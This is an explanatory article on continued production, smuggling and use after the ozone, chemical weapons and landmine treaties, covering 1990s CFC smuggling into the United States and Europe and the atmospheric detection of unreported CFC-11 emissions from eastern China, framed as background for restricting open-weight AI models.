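# Illicit production and continued use after the chemical weapons, ozone and landmine agreements, and what they imply for restricting AI models

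## What did the three agreements ban, and what was left outside them?

Between 1987 and 1997, governments agreed to give up three things that many countries were already making and using: chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (the Montreal Protocol), poison gas (the Chemical Weapons Convention), and landmines that go off when a person steps on them (the Mine Ban Treaty). All three agreements greatly reduced production and use, but none eliminated them. Smugglers sold banned refrigerants in the 1990s, factories in eastern China later made one of the banned gases without reporting it, Syria's government attacked its own population with chemical weapons, and soldiers and rebels still lay mines in more than a dozen countries.

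An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. People compare restrictions on such models with these treaties because governments would again be trying to restrict something already widely held, and there is a record of how much stayed in circulation despite the treaties.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, which made them close to ideal for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and the bubbles in plastic foam. Because they are so unreactive, CFCs that escape into the air last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. The lifetime of CFC-12, the main refrigerant, is more than 100 years, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*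 (2022). In the stratosphere, sunlight breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chemicals that the protocol controls for this reason are usually called ozone-depleting substances, or ODS.

In the mid-1980s the world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. Governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September of that year, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The first list covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used to put out fires, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). The agency is a campaign group that has investigated the illegal trade in these chemicals since the mid-1990s. Later meetings of the member countries lengthened the list and tightened the timetable.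 The final timetable for richer countries froze CFC production at the 1986 level, then cut it to a quarter of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1 January 1996.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person per year had ten more years. Richer members paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Factories in richer countries could also go on making CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of developing ones, up to their average for 1995 to 1997. That allowance fell to 80 per cent of the average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005 and 15 per cent in 2007. It ended in 2010, as did the developing countries' own right to produce CFCs. So in the late 1990s Chinese firms could lawfully make CFCs for customers at home, while German firms could not. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that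 China later agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years before the deadline, with money from the Multilateral Fund.

The Montreal Protocol's definitions exempt more than its timetable suggests. "Production" excludes recycled material and feedstock, meaning a chemical used up in making another. A "controlled substance" excludes anything already inside a manufactured product, so the protocol never required anyone to give up a refrigerator containing CFC-12. Members can also vote to allow uses they agree are essential, and asthma inhalers were the best-known case.

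The Montreal Protocol relies mainly on governments to report their own compliance, and it has no inspectors. Each member sends the secretariat its yearly figures for production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. In 1997 the members agreed that each country would have to license every import and export of controlled substances, including used and recycled material, from 2000 or soon after. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its suppliers and customers, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

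CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists can measure how much of each gas the atmosphere holds and estimate global emissions without relying on government reports. The method is much better at estimating global totals than at identifying who is responsible. The World Meteorological Organization warns that gaps in the monitoring network leave many source regions poorly covered.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

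The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It forbids members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Far fewer countries held chemical weapons than made or used CFCs, but eight states eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Almost every country now belongs to the convention; Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few that don't.

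The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits certain uses of toxic chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves, according to The Trench, a website on disarmament. Chemists could have got round a ban on a list of poisons by inventing a new one. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the convention), every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement.

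Chlorine, for example, may lawfully be used to disinfect water and in bulk by factories. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the OPCW, also lists it as a choking agent, because it makes the lungs fill with fluid. The same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Similarly, police may use tear gas on a riot, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has by far the strongest verification system of the three agreements. A new member has 30 days to submit its declarations, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. The convention sorts chemicals of particular concern into three lists, called schedules, and members report on the civilian plants that make, process or consume them. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes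 the routine inspections that follow as cooperative. Inspectors check whether a declaration is complete and accurate, but do not act as investigators. A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at very short notice, at any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reinforces its ban with trade rules. Members may transfer chemicals on the first two schedules only to each other. They may sell chemicals on the third schedule to non-members only if they receive a certificate of end use and a promise not to pass the chemicals on.

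Two gaps in the Chemical Weapons Convention matter for what happened later. First, chlorine is on none of its schedules, so routine declarations and inspections largely don't cover it, and national governments are left to control it. Second, the convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility excludes any plant that can make less than a tonne a year. Anything a small laboratory makes for an attack is still a chemical weapon, and Article VII requires members to make producing it a crime, but they can enforce that only if they find the laboratory. The OPCW mentions "domestic settings" among the places where chemical weapons could re-emerge.

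### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997 and entered into force on 1 March 1999. More than fifty countries had made antipersonnel mines at some point. Members have since destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban.

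The landmine treaty covers any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not cover charges that a soldier fires by remote control, or mines meant to be triggered only by a vehicle, even if they carry a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them. A home-made bomb under a pressure plate is also banned if a footstep is enough to trigger it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counts these improvised mines as antipersonnel mines, which matters because armed groups often build their own.

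Members must immediately stop using, making and transferring mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten years, which can be extended, to clear mined land. They may keep a small number of mines to train deminers.

No inspectorate checks whether members meet these duties. Each member reports once a year, by 30 April, on its stocks, its mined areas and its progress in destroying both. A government that doubts another's report can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the government that asked, the members can meet and vote to send up to nine experts, who may stay for 14 days and spend no more than seven at any one site. This takes a majority of governments willing to embarrass a fellow member, though the suspected state can also invite a mission itself. The procedure is slow.

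In practice, campaigners do the monitoring. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, set up Landmine Monitor in 1998 to report each year on who is keeping to the treaty. Landmine Monitor describes itself as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". Its editors gather public information and do not send researchers into war zones. They can often establish that someone has laid new mines in a country, but much less often how many. On Ukraine, for example, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reported growing signs of use in 2024 and 2025, though the scale was unclear.

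The treaty's other weakness is its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea never joined. Landmine Monitor still lists twelve states outside the treaty, including Russia, China and India, as developing, producing or acquiring antipersonnel mines. The treaty had 166 members before five European countries bordering or close to Russia withdrew, as the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* records. It now has 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story.

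### Leakage and its four channels

Here, "leakage" means production, trade or use of a banned or restricted thing that continues after an agreement takes effect. It covers more than cheating. For example, Russia's laying of antipersonnel mines in Ukraine counts as leakage even though Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and so isn't violating it.

A leakage rate is leakage divided by a baseline, so it means little unless the baseline is stated. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China made 4,500 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and 44,000 tonnes in 1996, which was legal because developing countries had a grace period. The 1996 figure is 980 per cent of China's own 1986 output, but a little over 4 per cent of the roughly one million tonnes the world was making before the protocol.

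Leakage reaches the world through four channels.

**Smugglers can bring in banned goods from countries where those goods are still legal.** The Montreal Protocol created this opportunity by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Environmental Investigation Agency argues that the staggered timetable, which nobody in 1987 expected to cause trouble, guaranteed smugglers a cheap and plentiful supply. Unrestricted trade in recycled CFCs also helped, since traders could pass off new material as recycled.

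**Hidden production** occurs when a factory inside a member country makes a banned product and nobody reports it. The leading example is the emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to blow foam, that were found in the atmosphere years after its production should have stopped. Weapons that a government leaves out of its declaration also belong in this category, because they are missing from the official figures.

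**Exempted uses** are a legal form of leakage that governments agreed to in advance, such as using CFCs as feedstock or keeping mines to train deminers. An exemption can still allow more leakage than its drafters expected. The World Meteorological Organization suspects that leaks of feedstocks and by-products cause some of the unexplained emissions of other controlled gases.

**Some use is by actors who never agreed to the ban.** These are either states or non-state armed groups, which are organised forces that belong to no government and cannot join a treaty even if they want to. Almost no CFC use falls into this category, because every country joined the ozone agreement. For landmines, it may well be the largest category. ABC News reported in November that the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new use by the governments of Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, none of them members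 of the treaty, and by armed groups in twelve countries. Ten of those twelve countries are members and must punish anyone who lays mines on their territory, but this is hard while their armies are still fighting the groups responsible.

Some cases fit none of the four. Ukraine, a member of the landmine treaty, has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not allow. Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine has been using mines, which is a plain violation committed more or less openly. Finland and Poland have left the treaty lawfully, so any mines their armies lay from now on would count as use by non-members, although the same act would have been a breach two years ago.

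## How did CFC smuggling work in the 1990s, and what reduced it?

In the 1990s people smuggled CFCs mainly to refill car air conditioners. American cars built before 1994 used CFC-12, often called by its trade name, Freon, and the Associated Press reported in January 1997 that about 80 million of them were still running. When the gas leaked out and the air conditioner stopped cooling, the owner could have a garage add a few pounds of CFC-12 or convert the system to HFC-134a, the ozone-safe gas in newer cars. McGrory (1995), in *Smugglers Find Big Profits in Soon-to-Be Banned Freon*, put the price of a top-up at more than $100 and a conversion at $200 to $600.

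### Why smuggling paid

The United States made CFC-12 expensive before banning it. In 1990 the federal government began taxing sales at $1.37 a pound, and by 1995 the rate was $5.35. Over the same years it cut the amount that companies could make or import. A Miami garage owner told McGrory that the price of a 30-pound cylinder had risen from $19.95 to $265 in a few years. About $160 of the new price was tax. Smugglers who avoided the tax could undercut honest dealers and still make a large profit, so smuggling began before the ban.

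The US ban on making and importing CFC-12 took effect in January 1996. Stock already in the country stayed legal, and the Justice Department expected it to last about two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. This made smuggled CFC-12 harder to detect, because a cylinder in a garage's storeroom could have been legal stock. Motorists seldom knew whether they were buying legal or smuggled CFC-12, as Hanley (1996) pointed out in *Freon Addiction Hard to Break*.

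Meanwhile the gas was cheap and plentiful abroad. Factories in India, China and Mexico could lawfully keep making it. Hanley found that Indian producers had a surplus because Western companies were underselling them in countries where CFCs were still legal. Russian factories also went on producing CFCs, although Russia counted as an industrialised country and was no longer allowed to. It was in breach of the Montreal Protocol in 1996, according to a study of the protocol by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

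In January 1997 the Associated Press reported that CFC-12 cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the American black market. Four shipping containers that Malaysian customs seized in 2000 held 4,600 cylinders between them, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. If these were standard 30-pound cylinders, each container carried about 34,500 pounds of gas. At the 1997 prices, that much CFC-12 would have cost less than $69,000 abroad and sold for roughly $450,000 to $690,000 in the United States, a gross profit of about $380,000 to $620,000. Smugglers had to pay for freight, false papers and middlemen out of this, and an importer selling in bulk wouldn't have got the full street price.

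The price gap between the international market and the United States seems to have widened after the ban. In March 1996, Hanley reported prices of about $70 a cylinder on the international market and $250 for taxed gas in the United States. Eleven months later, *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* (Chatterjee, 1997) reported less than $35 abroad and $500 in the United States.

### How the gas got in

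The biggest loads came in as goods in transit. A shipper could land CFC-12 in an American port untaxed if the papers listed a destination in another country. Chatterjee describes the usual route. Traders bought gas in China, India or Russia and sent it through Britain to Miami, with a Latin American or Caribbean destination on the documents. The containers were supposed to go by rail from Miami to New York and then leave the country, but many went to local warehouses instead.

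In June 1995, according to a Department of Justice indictment, one trader brought Russian Freon into Houston with papers showing it was bound for Mexico, moved it into unmarked containers, and sold it from an auto body shop in New York. He then tried to send the empty original containers on to Mexico to match the paperwork, but customs officers seized them.

Other smugglers passed off new gas as recycled. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls this amount unfeasibly large, since Russia was still making new CFCs and offered no incentive to recover old ones. When the agency's investigators posed as buyers in 1997, one Chinese supplier offered them fake recycling certificates. Another said some customers asked for less pure gas so that it would pass as used.

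False labels were just as common. Smugglers shipped CFC-12 in cylinders marked as HFC-134a or as HCFC-22, a refrigerant that does less damage to ozone and was still legal. They stacked a layer of genuine HCFC-22 by the container doors in case an inspector opened them.

Some loads were tiny. A customs official told The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* about a taco stand in Tijuana that also sold one-pound cans of Freon, which a customer could pocket and carry across the border. In May 2000 a police patrol in Fort Lauderdale found about 90 cylinders in false compartments on a motor boat, according to the EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling Charges* (2000). (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

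By January 1997 the trade was moving from Miami to the Mexican border, according to George Weise, the head of the US Customs Service. He called this a "dramatic shift" and compared it to the way drug smugglers had changed routes. Chatterjee wrote that there were few seizures in Miami by February, but officials thought the gas might just be coming in elsewhere.

### How much came in

US officials estimated that smugglers brought in at least 20 million pounds (about 9,100 tonnes) of CFCs in 1996, enough to top up six or seven million cars at three pounds each. The authorities had seized 1.5 million pounds since 1994. That equals 7.5 per cent of the 1996 estimate, but the seizures were spread over three years, so the share of smuggled CFCs that officers caught was probably lower.

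Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press explained how officials had arrived at 20 million pounds. Kevin Fay, the director of an industry association, had already used that number in May 1995, along with a figure of $100 million a year in lost tax, according to the Roanoke Times' *Freon Smuggler Pleads Guilty to Clean-Air Violation* (1995). His two figures are consistent, since a tax of $5.35 a pound on 20 million pounds comes to $107 million. But some of the association's members made substitutes for CFCs and were losing sales to smugglers. The estimate also stayed the same after a ban replaced the tax, which is odd. A joint industry and government estimate from 1995 was twice as high.

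Court cases are better evidence, because they rest on shipping documents. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that one Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes under false re-export papers. Prosecutors charged a Miami refrigerant dealer with importing over 4,000 tons. Adding the two figures could count some of the same gas twice, but the dealer's alleged imports alone equal 40 per cent of the supposed yearly total. A trade of thousands of tonnes a year is therefore easy to believe. US authorities later estimated illegal imports of CFC-12 in 1994–95 at 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes, a range that probably reflects what was known better than a single round number does.

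Estimates of worldwide smuggling range from 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman, 2001), a report for the Environmental Investigation Agency, gave 20,000 tonnes for the mid-1990s, or over 12 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting substances. The OECD used the same figure. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported some 30,000 tonnes, mostly from Russian factories, and *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the European industry group EFCTC, gives up to 38,000. The highest figure, 40,000 tonnes for the late 1990s, is in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances* and is twice the agency's figure for the mid-1990s.

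Industry analysts estimated the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. As a rough check, adding the official American figure gives 19,000 to 29,000 tonnes. This total is nearer the bottom of the range, but it excludes all other markets.

Many accounts say that CFCs were second only to cocaine among the contraband passing through Miami, which is a stronger claim than officials first made. In November 1995 Thomas Watts-FitzGerald, the federal prosecutor in charge of the Miami cases, told McGrory that CFC-12 was the second most smuggled product in South Florida, after drugs. A few months later the Customs Service described it as its No. 2 problem, again behind drugs in general. By September 1997 The Economist, in a line that the OECD study quotes, had ranked it behind only cocaine by "street value". *HFC Smuggling* (Welch 2017) quotes a prosecutor who said that importers got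 "a better return on their investment than cocaine".

None of these accounts gives figures for the comparison. Watts-FitzGerald's original remark is believable because he saw the cases, although he had reason to want them taken seriously. The versions about cocaine's value or profits have no visible support.

### Prosecutions in America and Europe

In January 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted two men for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12. It was the first known case of its kind under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, according to the Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*. One of the men pleaded guilty that May and agreed to testify against others. The other man's lawyer argued that the act didn't cover Freon imports, but the judge refused to dismiss the case.

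Customs agents, the EPA, the tax authorities and Justice Department lawyers worked together in a Miami task force called Operation Cool Breeze. Tax investigators were useful because much of the crime was tax evasion. In September 1996 the task force's work led to charges against Refrigeration U.S.A., the dealer with over 4,000 tons, and three Miami residents. The Department of Justice's *Miami Federal Grand Jury Indicts Four in Multi-Million Dollar "Freon" Excise Tax* (1996) put the unpaid tax at more than $22 million.

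The EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances on the Black Market* gives the outcome of what appears to be the same case, without naming the company. Its president went to prison for 37 months and forfeited over $13 million, and the court fined the company over $37 million. The company had imported more than 8 million pounds of CFCs, over five times what agents seized nationwide between 1994 and January 1997. Investigators evidently found far more by checking shipping and tax records than customs officers did by opening containers.

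Cool Breeze had produced 17 convictions by January 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Courts nationwide convicted 119 people of smuggling ozone-depleting substances between 1998 and mid-2003, counting guilty pleas, and sentenced them to a total of 76 years in prison. Some defence lawyers thought this absurd, and one complained to McGrory that the government was jailing people for selling something Kmart had stocked for years.

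Europe was slower to act. In 1996 the European Union disbanded a group it had set up to study illegal trade, because the group had found too little evidence. The next year a Belgian company grew suspicious of "recycled" refrigerant it had bought from a German firm, Taifun, because the cylinders had Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, which meant the gas couldn't have been recycled. The company told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

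The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. At the time, CFC-12 cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in Europe as recycled gas. In 2001 Taifun's director received a suspended sentence and a fine of about €230,000, less than the gross profit on ten tonnes of CFC-12.

### What reduced the trade

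By 2001 Clark and Newman saw encouraging signs that smuggling into the United States and Europe had declined, though they still called the American market lucrative. Several things had changed within a few years of each other, and their order gives some indication of which ones contributed to the decline.

Policing was the first thing that reduced the smuggling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which often criticises governments for doing too little, credits American prosecutions with creating an effective deterrent by the late 1990s. But some of the trade only moved elsewhere. A Miami customs agent told The Christian Science Monitor that his office had taught smugglers to "try it someplace else", and the article reported that they had gone to rural Texas, the Canadian border and poorer countries.

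Demand was shrinking over the same period. Carmakers had stopped using CFC-12, so fewer cars needed it as old ones were scrapped. Converting an old car to use a substitute was also getting cheaper, and by January 1997 the Justice Department put the cost at no more than $300. But topping up a leaky car with two or three summers left in it was usually cheaper still, so scrapping probably reduced demand more than conversion did. European producers told Hanley that sales of substitutes had grown only half as fast as they had projected, apparently because smuggled gas was so easy to get. Operators of large cooling plants mostly avoided the black market because a contaminated batch could damage expensive equipment, so smugglers depended on a shrinking number of old cars.

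Import and export licensing came too late to explain the decline in American smuggling. It started in 2000, and only 63 countries had ratified it by October 2001. It did give customs officers a legal basis for seizing unlicensed shipments and let importing and exporting countries compare records. But the OECD noted that exporters didn't have to notify the importing country in advance or get its consent.

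Licensing also works only as well as it is enforced. Nepal capped its CFC imports for 2001 at 26 tonnes, but Clark and Newman found that traders there already held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes. The European Union's ban on selling and using CFCs probably helped more in its own market, because illegal CFCs are easier to spot when hardly any legal CFCs are left.

Russia, the main source of smuggled CFCs in the mid-1990s, was the last to close its factories, after foreign donors agreed to pay its producers to stop. The World Bank paid $17.3 million to seven companies once inspectors had confirmed the closures, and planned to monitor the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The Global Environment Facility calculated that the whole programme cost about 20 cents per kilogram of yearly capacity. That was a low price, given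 that the CFCs smuggled into the United States in 1996 were worth $260 million to $400 million at street prices.

The payments can't have caused most of the fall in Russian output, though. World Bank figures show production of ozone-depleting substances dropping from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998, before the plants closed. Russia had also restricted its exports in July 1996, and by the time of the Taifun case China had replaced it as the main source of contraband. The payments did guard against production restarting. The seven companies could still have made about 140,000 tonnes a year, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, and could have restarted idle plants whenever prices made it profitable.

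Policing and falling demand therefore seem to be the main reasons the American trade declined, and the Russian closures made a revival less likely. Worldwide, CFC smuggling lasted longer because smugglers found new customers. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption from July 1999, and smuggling into them increased around the same time. Smugglers brought CFCs into India from Nepal, where the import tax was 5 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in India. Porters hid cylinders in sacks and often wheeled them over the border on handcarts. Clark and Newman estimated the total at around 880 tonnes between early 1999 and March 2000, about 12 per cent of India's consumption. Most of this gas came from European factories that were still allowed to make CFCs for the developing world.

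In 2006 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year were entering developing countries illegally. Smugglers did not lose their last large legal source until developing countries stopped making CFCs, in 2010 at the latest. The CFC-11 that Chinese factories made after that was unreported from the start.

### Smuggling today

Smugglers now deal in the gases that replaced CFCs. These are HCFCs, which countries are also phasing out, and HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The European Union began cutting its supply of HFCs in 2015. By 2018 prices had risen to six to thirteen times their earlier level and illegal imports had surged, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, which puts the illegal trade in 2021 at 20 to 30 per cent of the legal one. European authorities seized more than 918 tonnes of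 HFCs between 2018 and 2020, and a Spanish-led operation in 2022 seized another 111 tonnes of refrigerants, worth €11 million, and led to 27 arrests. The agency's 2024 report, *More Chilling Than Ever*, found that significant trafficking continued. Official totals omit much of what is seized. Governments had reported seizures of about 1,781 tonnes of all controlled gases from 2002 to early 2023, while the agency counted 5,866 tonnes from public sources. Profits also remain large. In 2020 an HFC producer estimated that one illegal shipment into the European Union could earn €200,000, while the fine could be as low as €5,000.

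## How were the unexpected CFC-11 emissions found, traced and stopped?

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. After the final ban in 2010, emissions should have fallen every year as the gas left in old foam and cooling equipment leaked out. Instead, they rose in 2013 and stayed high until 2018. Scientists used air measurements to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China and concluded that factories were making the gas again. Emissions dropped in 2019, the year after the discovery became public.

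### A slower fall

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air at twelve remote sites, including Greenland, Hawaii and the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind is bringing clean air, staff fill two flasks and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Automatic instruments at some sites also analyse the air several times a day.

In May 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported a change in these measurements. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year, or 0.85 per cent. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, or 0.4 per cent, although earlier projections had the fall speeding up. They calculated that the world had emitted 13 ± 5 Gg a year more in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012,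 an increase of about a quarter. (The number after ± is one standard deviation, here and below, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the range.)

The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel later reviewed the case with more years of data. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed from 0.8 per cent a year in 2002–2012 to 0.5 per cent a year in 2014–2018.

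### From concentrations to emissions

Scientists get from these percentages to tonnes with a mass balance. The total mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, called its burden, grows with emissions and shrinks as sunlight destroys the gas in the stratosphere. The amount destroyed each year is roughly the burden divided by the gas's average lifetime, so:

change in burden per year = emissions − (burden ÷ lifetime)

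Chipperfield and colleagues give CFC-11 an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years. They also calculate that a sudden release of 100 Gg would increase the amount in the air by 1.9 per cent, which implies a total of about 5,300 Gg. Dividing that total by the lifetime gives a loss of about 102 Gg a year, so the total would shrink by about 2 per cent a year if all emissions stopped.

From 2002 to 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere shrank by 0.8 per cent a year, or 42 Gg, so emissions must have replaced the other 60 Gg that was destroyed each year. From 2014 to 2018 it shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, or about 26 Gg, which means emissions were about 76 Gg a year, 16 Gg more than in the earlier period.

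This rough calculation treats the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere as constant. It was several per cent larger in the earlier period, so sunlight destroyed more of the gas each year and emissions were a little above 60 Gg. Correcting for this lowers the calculated increase to nearer the published 13 Gg.

The lifetime of CFC-11 could be anything from 43 to 67 years. The same calculation gives emissions of 81 Gg a year for 2002–2012 with the shorter lifetime and 37 Gg with the longer one. But the increase is 16 Gg either way, because changing the lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods by the same amount. Scientists could therefore be much surer that emissions had risen than of their total size.

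### Winds, old foam or new gas?

Winds could also have slowed the fall, because if they carried less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere for a few years, more would stay near the ground. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere that followed the recorded weather. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one. Unusual winds could explain part of the slowdown, however, and the team warned that their estimate of 13 Gg might be up to 50 per cent too high. A later analysis that corrected for the winds still gave 13 ± 7 Gg, and Chipperfield and colleagues dropped the warning.

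Two other observations pointed to emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so concentrations are always slightly higher in the north. The gap widened from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. It didn't widen in any of the simulations with constant emissions.

The second observation came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives polluted air from East Asia in autumn. Every autumn since 2009, the concentrations of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases common in that pollution, had risen and fallen together there. After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 started to rise and fall with them.

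Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Old foam still held a great deal of the gas, but to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years. If the cause had been more demolition of insulated buildings, emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Chemical plants can also make a little CFC-11 by accident, but the researchers expected them to capture or destroy nearly all of it.

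### Why it took five years

The extra emissions began in 2013 and became public about five years later, in 2018. The signal was small, since an extra 13 Gg a year raises the average concentration of about 230 parts per trillion by only a little over half a part per trillion.

Natural variation made the unexpected emissions harder to detect. According to a study cited by Chipperfield and colleagues, a regular cycle in the stratospheric winds causes errors in estimates of the yearly change in emissions of about 6 Gg on average and sometimes 10 Gg, so one high year is weak evidence of a real increase. Averaging over three to five years removes most of the error, but scientists have to wait for the data. Montzka was already presenting the uneven decline in CFC-11 at conferences in 2016, while still asking whether emissions or winds were the cause.

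### Tracing the source

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia for its measurements to be used to map emissions there. Mapping them requires detecting individual plumes of pollution, and two stations were close enough to do so: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, on a small Japanese island further south. Gosan lies 500 km north-east of Shanghai, and its prevailing wind is from the north-west, according to *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*.

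Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used the records from both islands. Most of the time an instrument at such a station measures the background level of CFC-11, which is much the same across the hemisphere. When polluted air blows in, the reading spikes. At Gosan these spikes stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012 and then grew. Between 2013 and 2017 some reached 50 to 70 ppt above background.

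Scientists trace a spike to its source by running a wind model backwards. They release thousands of imaginary particles at the station at the time of the measurement and use weather records to follow them back over the previous days. Emissions from the places where the particles pass close to the ground could have reached the instrument. The result, called a footprint, shows how much a given emission from each place would have raised the reading.

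A single footprint isn't enough to tell a small source nearby from a large one farther away in the same direction. But the wind keeps changing, so each measurement has a different footprint. A statistical procedure called an inversion finds the map of emissions that best reproduces the whole series of readings. Rigby and colleagues ran four inversions, which reduced the risk that the result was an artifact of one method.

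The researchers found that eastern China emitted about 7 Gg a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, their article in Dialogue Earth, attributes most of the increase to Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them. Chipperfield and colleagues give the rise as 7 ± 4 Gg a year, or 60 ± 40 per cent of the global increase. Because both the Chinese and global rises are uncertain, eastern China could have been responsible for anywhere from a fifth of the global increase to nearly all of it.

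A second group, Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues, checked the result in *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan*. They filled 135 steel canisters with air in Taiwan during the springs of 2014 to 2018 and measured CFC-11 and other industrial gases. When CFC-11 and another gas rise together, the ratio between them can be used to estimate CFC-11 emissions if the region's emissions of the other gas are already known. The group estimated Chinese emissions at 19 ± 5 Gg a year, about a quarter of the world total, and the rise in those emissions at 7 ± 5 Gg a year.

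The two estimates of the rise agree but are not fully independent. Adcock and colleagues took some of their figures for the other gases from measurements at Gosan and Hateruma, and their figures for earlier CFC-11 emissions from previous studies, including that of Rigby and colleagues. But their air samples were new, and these also pointed to eastern China.

### The part nobody located

If the central estimate is right, roughly 40 per cent of the global increase came from elsewhere. Stations can usually locate emissions only within about 1,000 km. Sunyoung Park, who worked on the tracing, explained in the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* that the East Asian stations cover only eastern China, western Japan and the Korean peninsula. Other stations in the same network cover parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia. South America, most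 of Africa and large parts of Asia were out of range.

The rest of China was also largely out of range. The inversions covered an area with only about 35 per cent of the country's population, so some of the missing emissions could have come from Chinese factories further inland. China had a suitable station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, but local contamination interrupted its CFC-11 record in mid-2011, less than two years before the increase began.

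None of the other regions the stations covered showed a similar rise. This doesn't narrow the search much, because nobody would expect a hidden factory in most of them.

### Signs of new production

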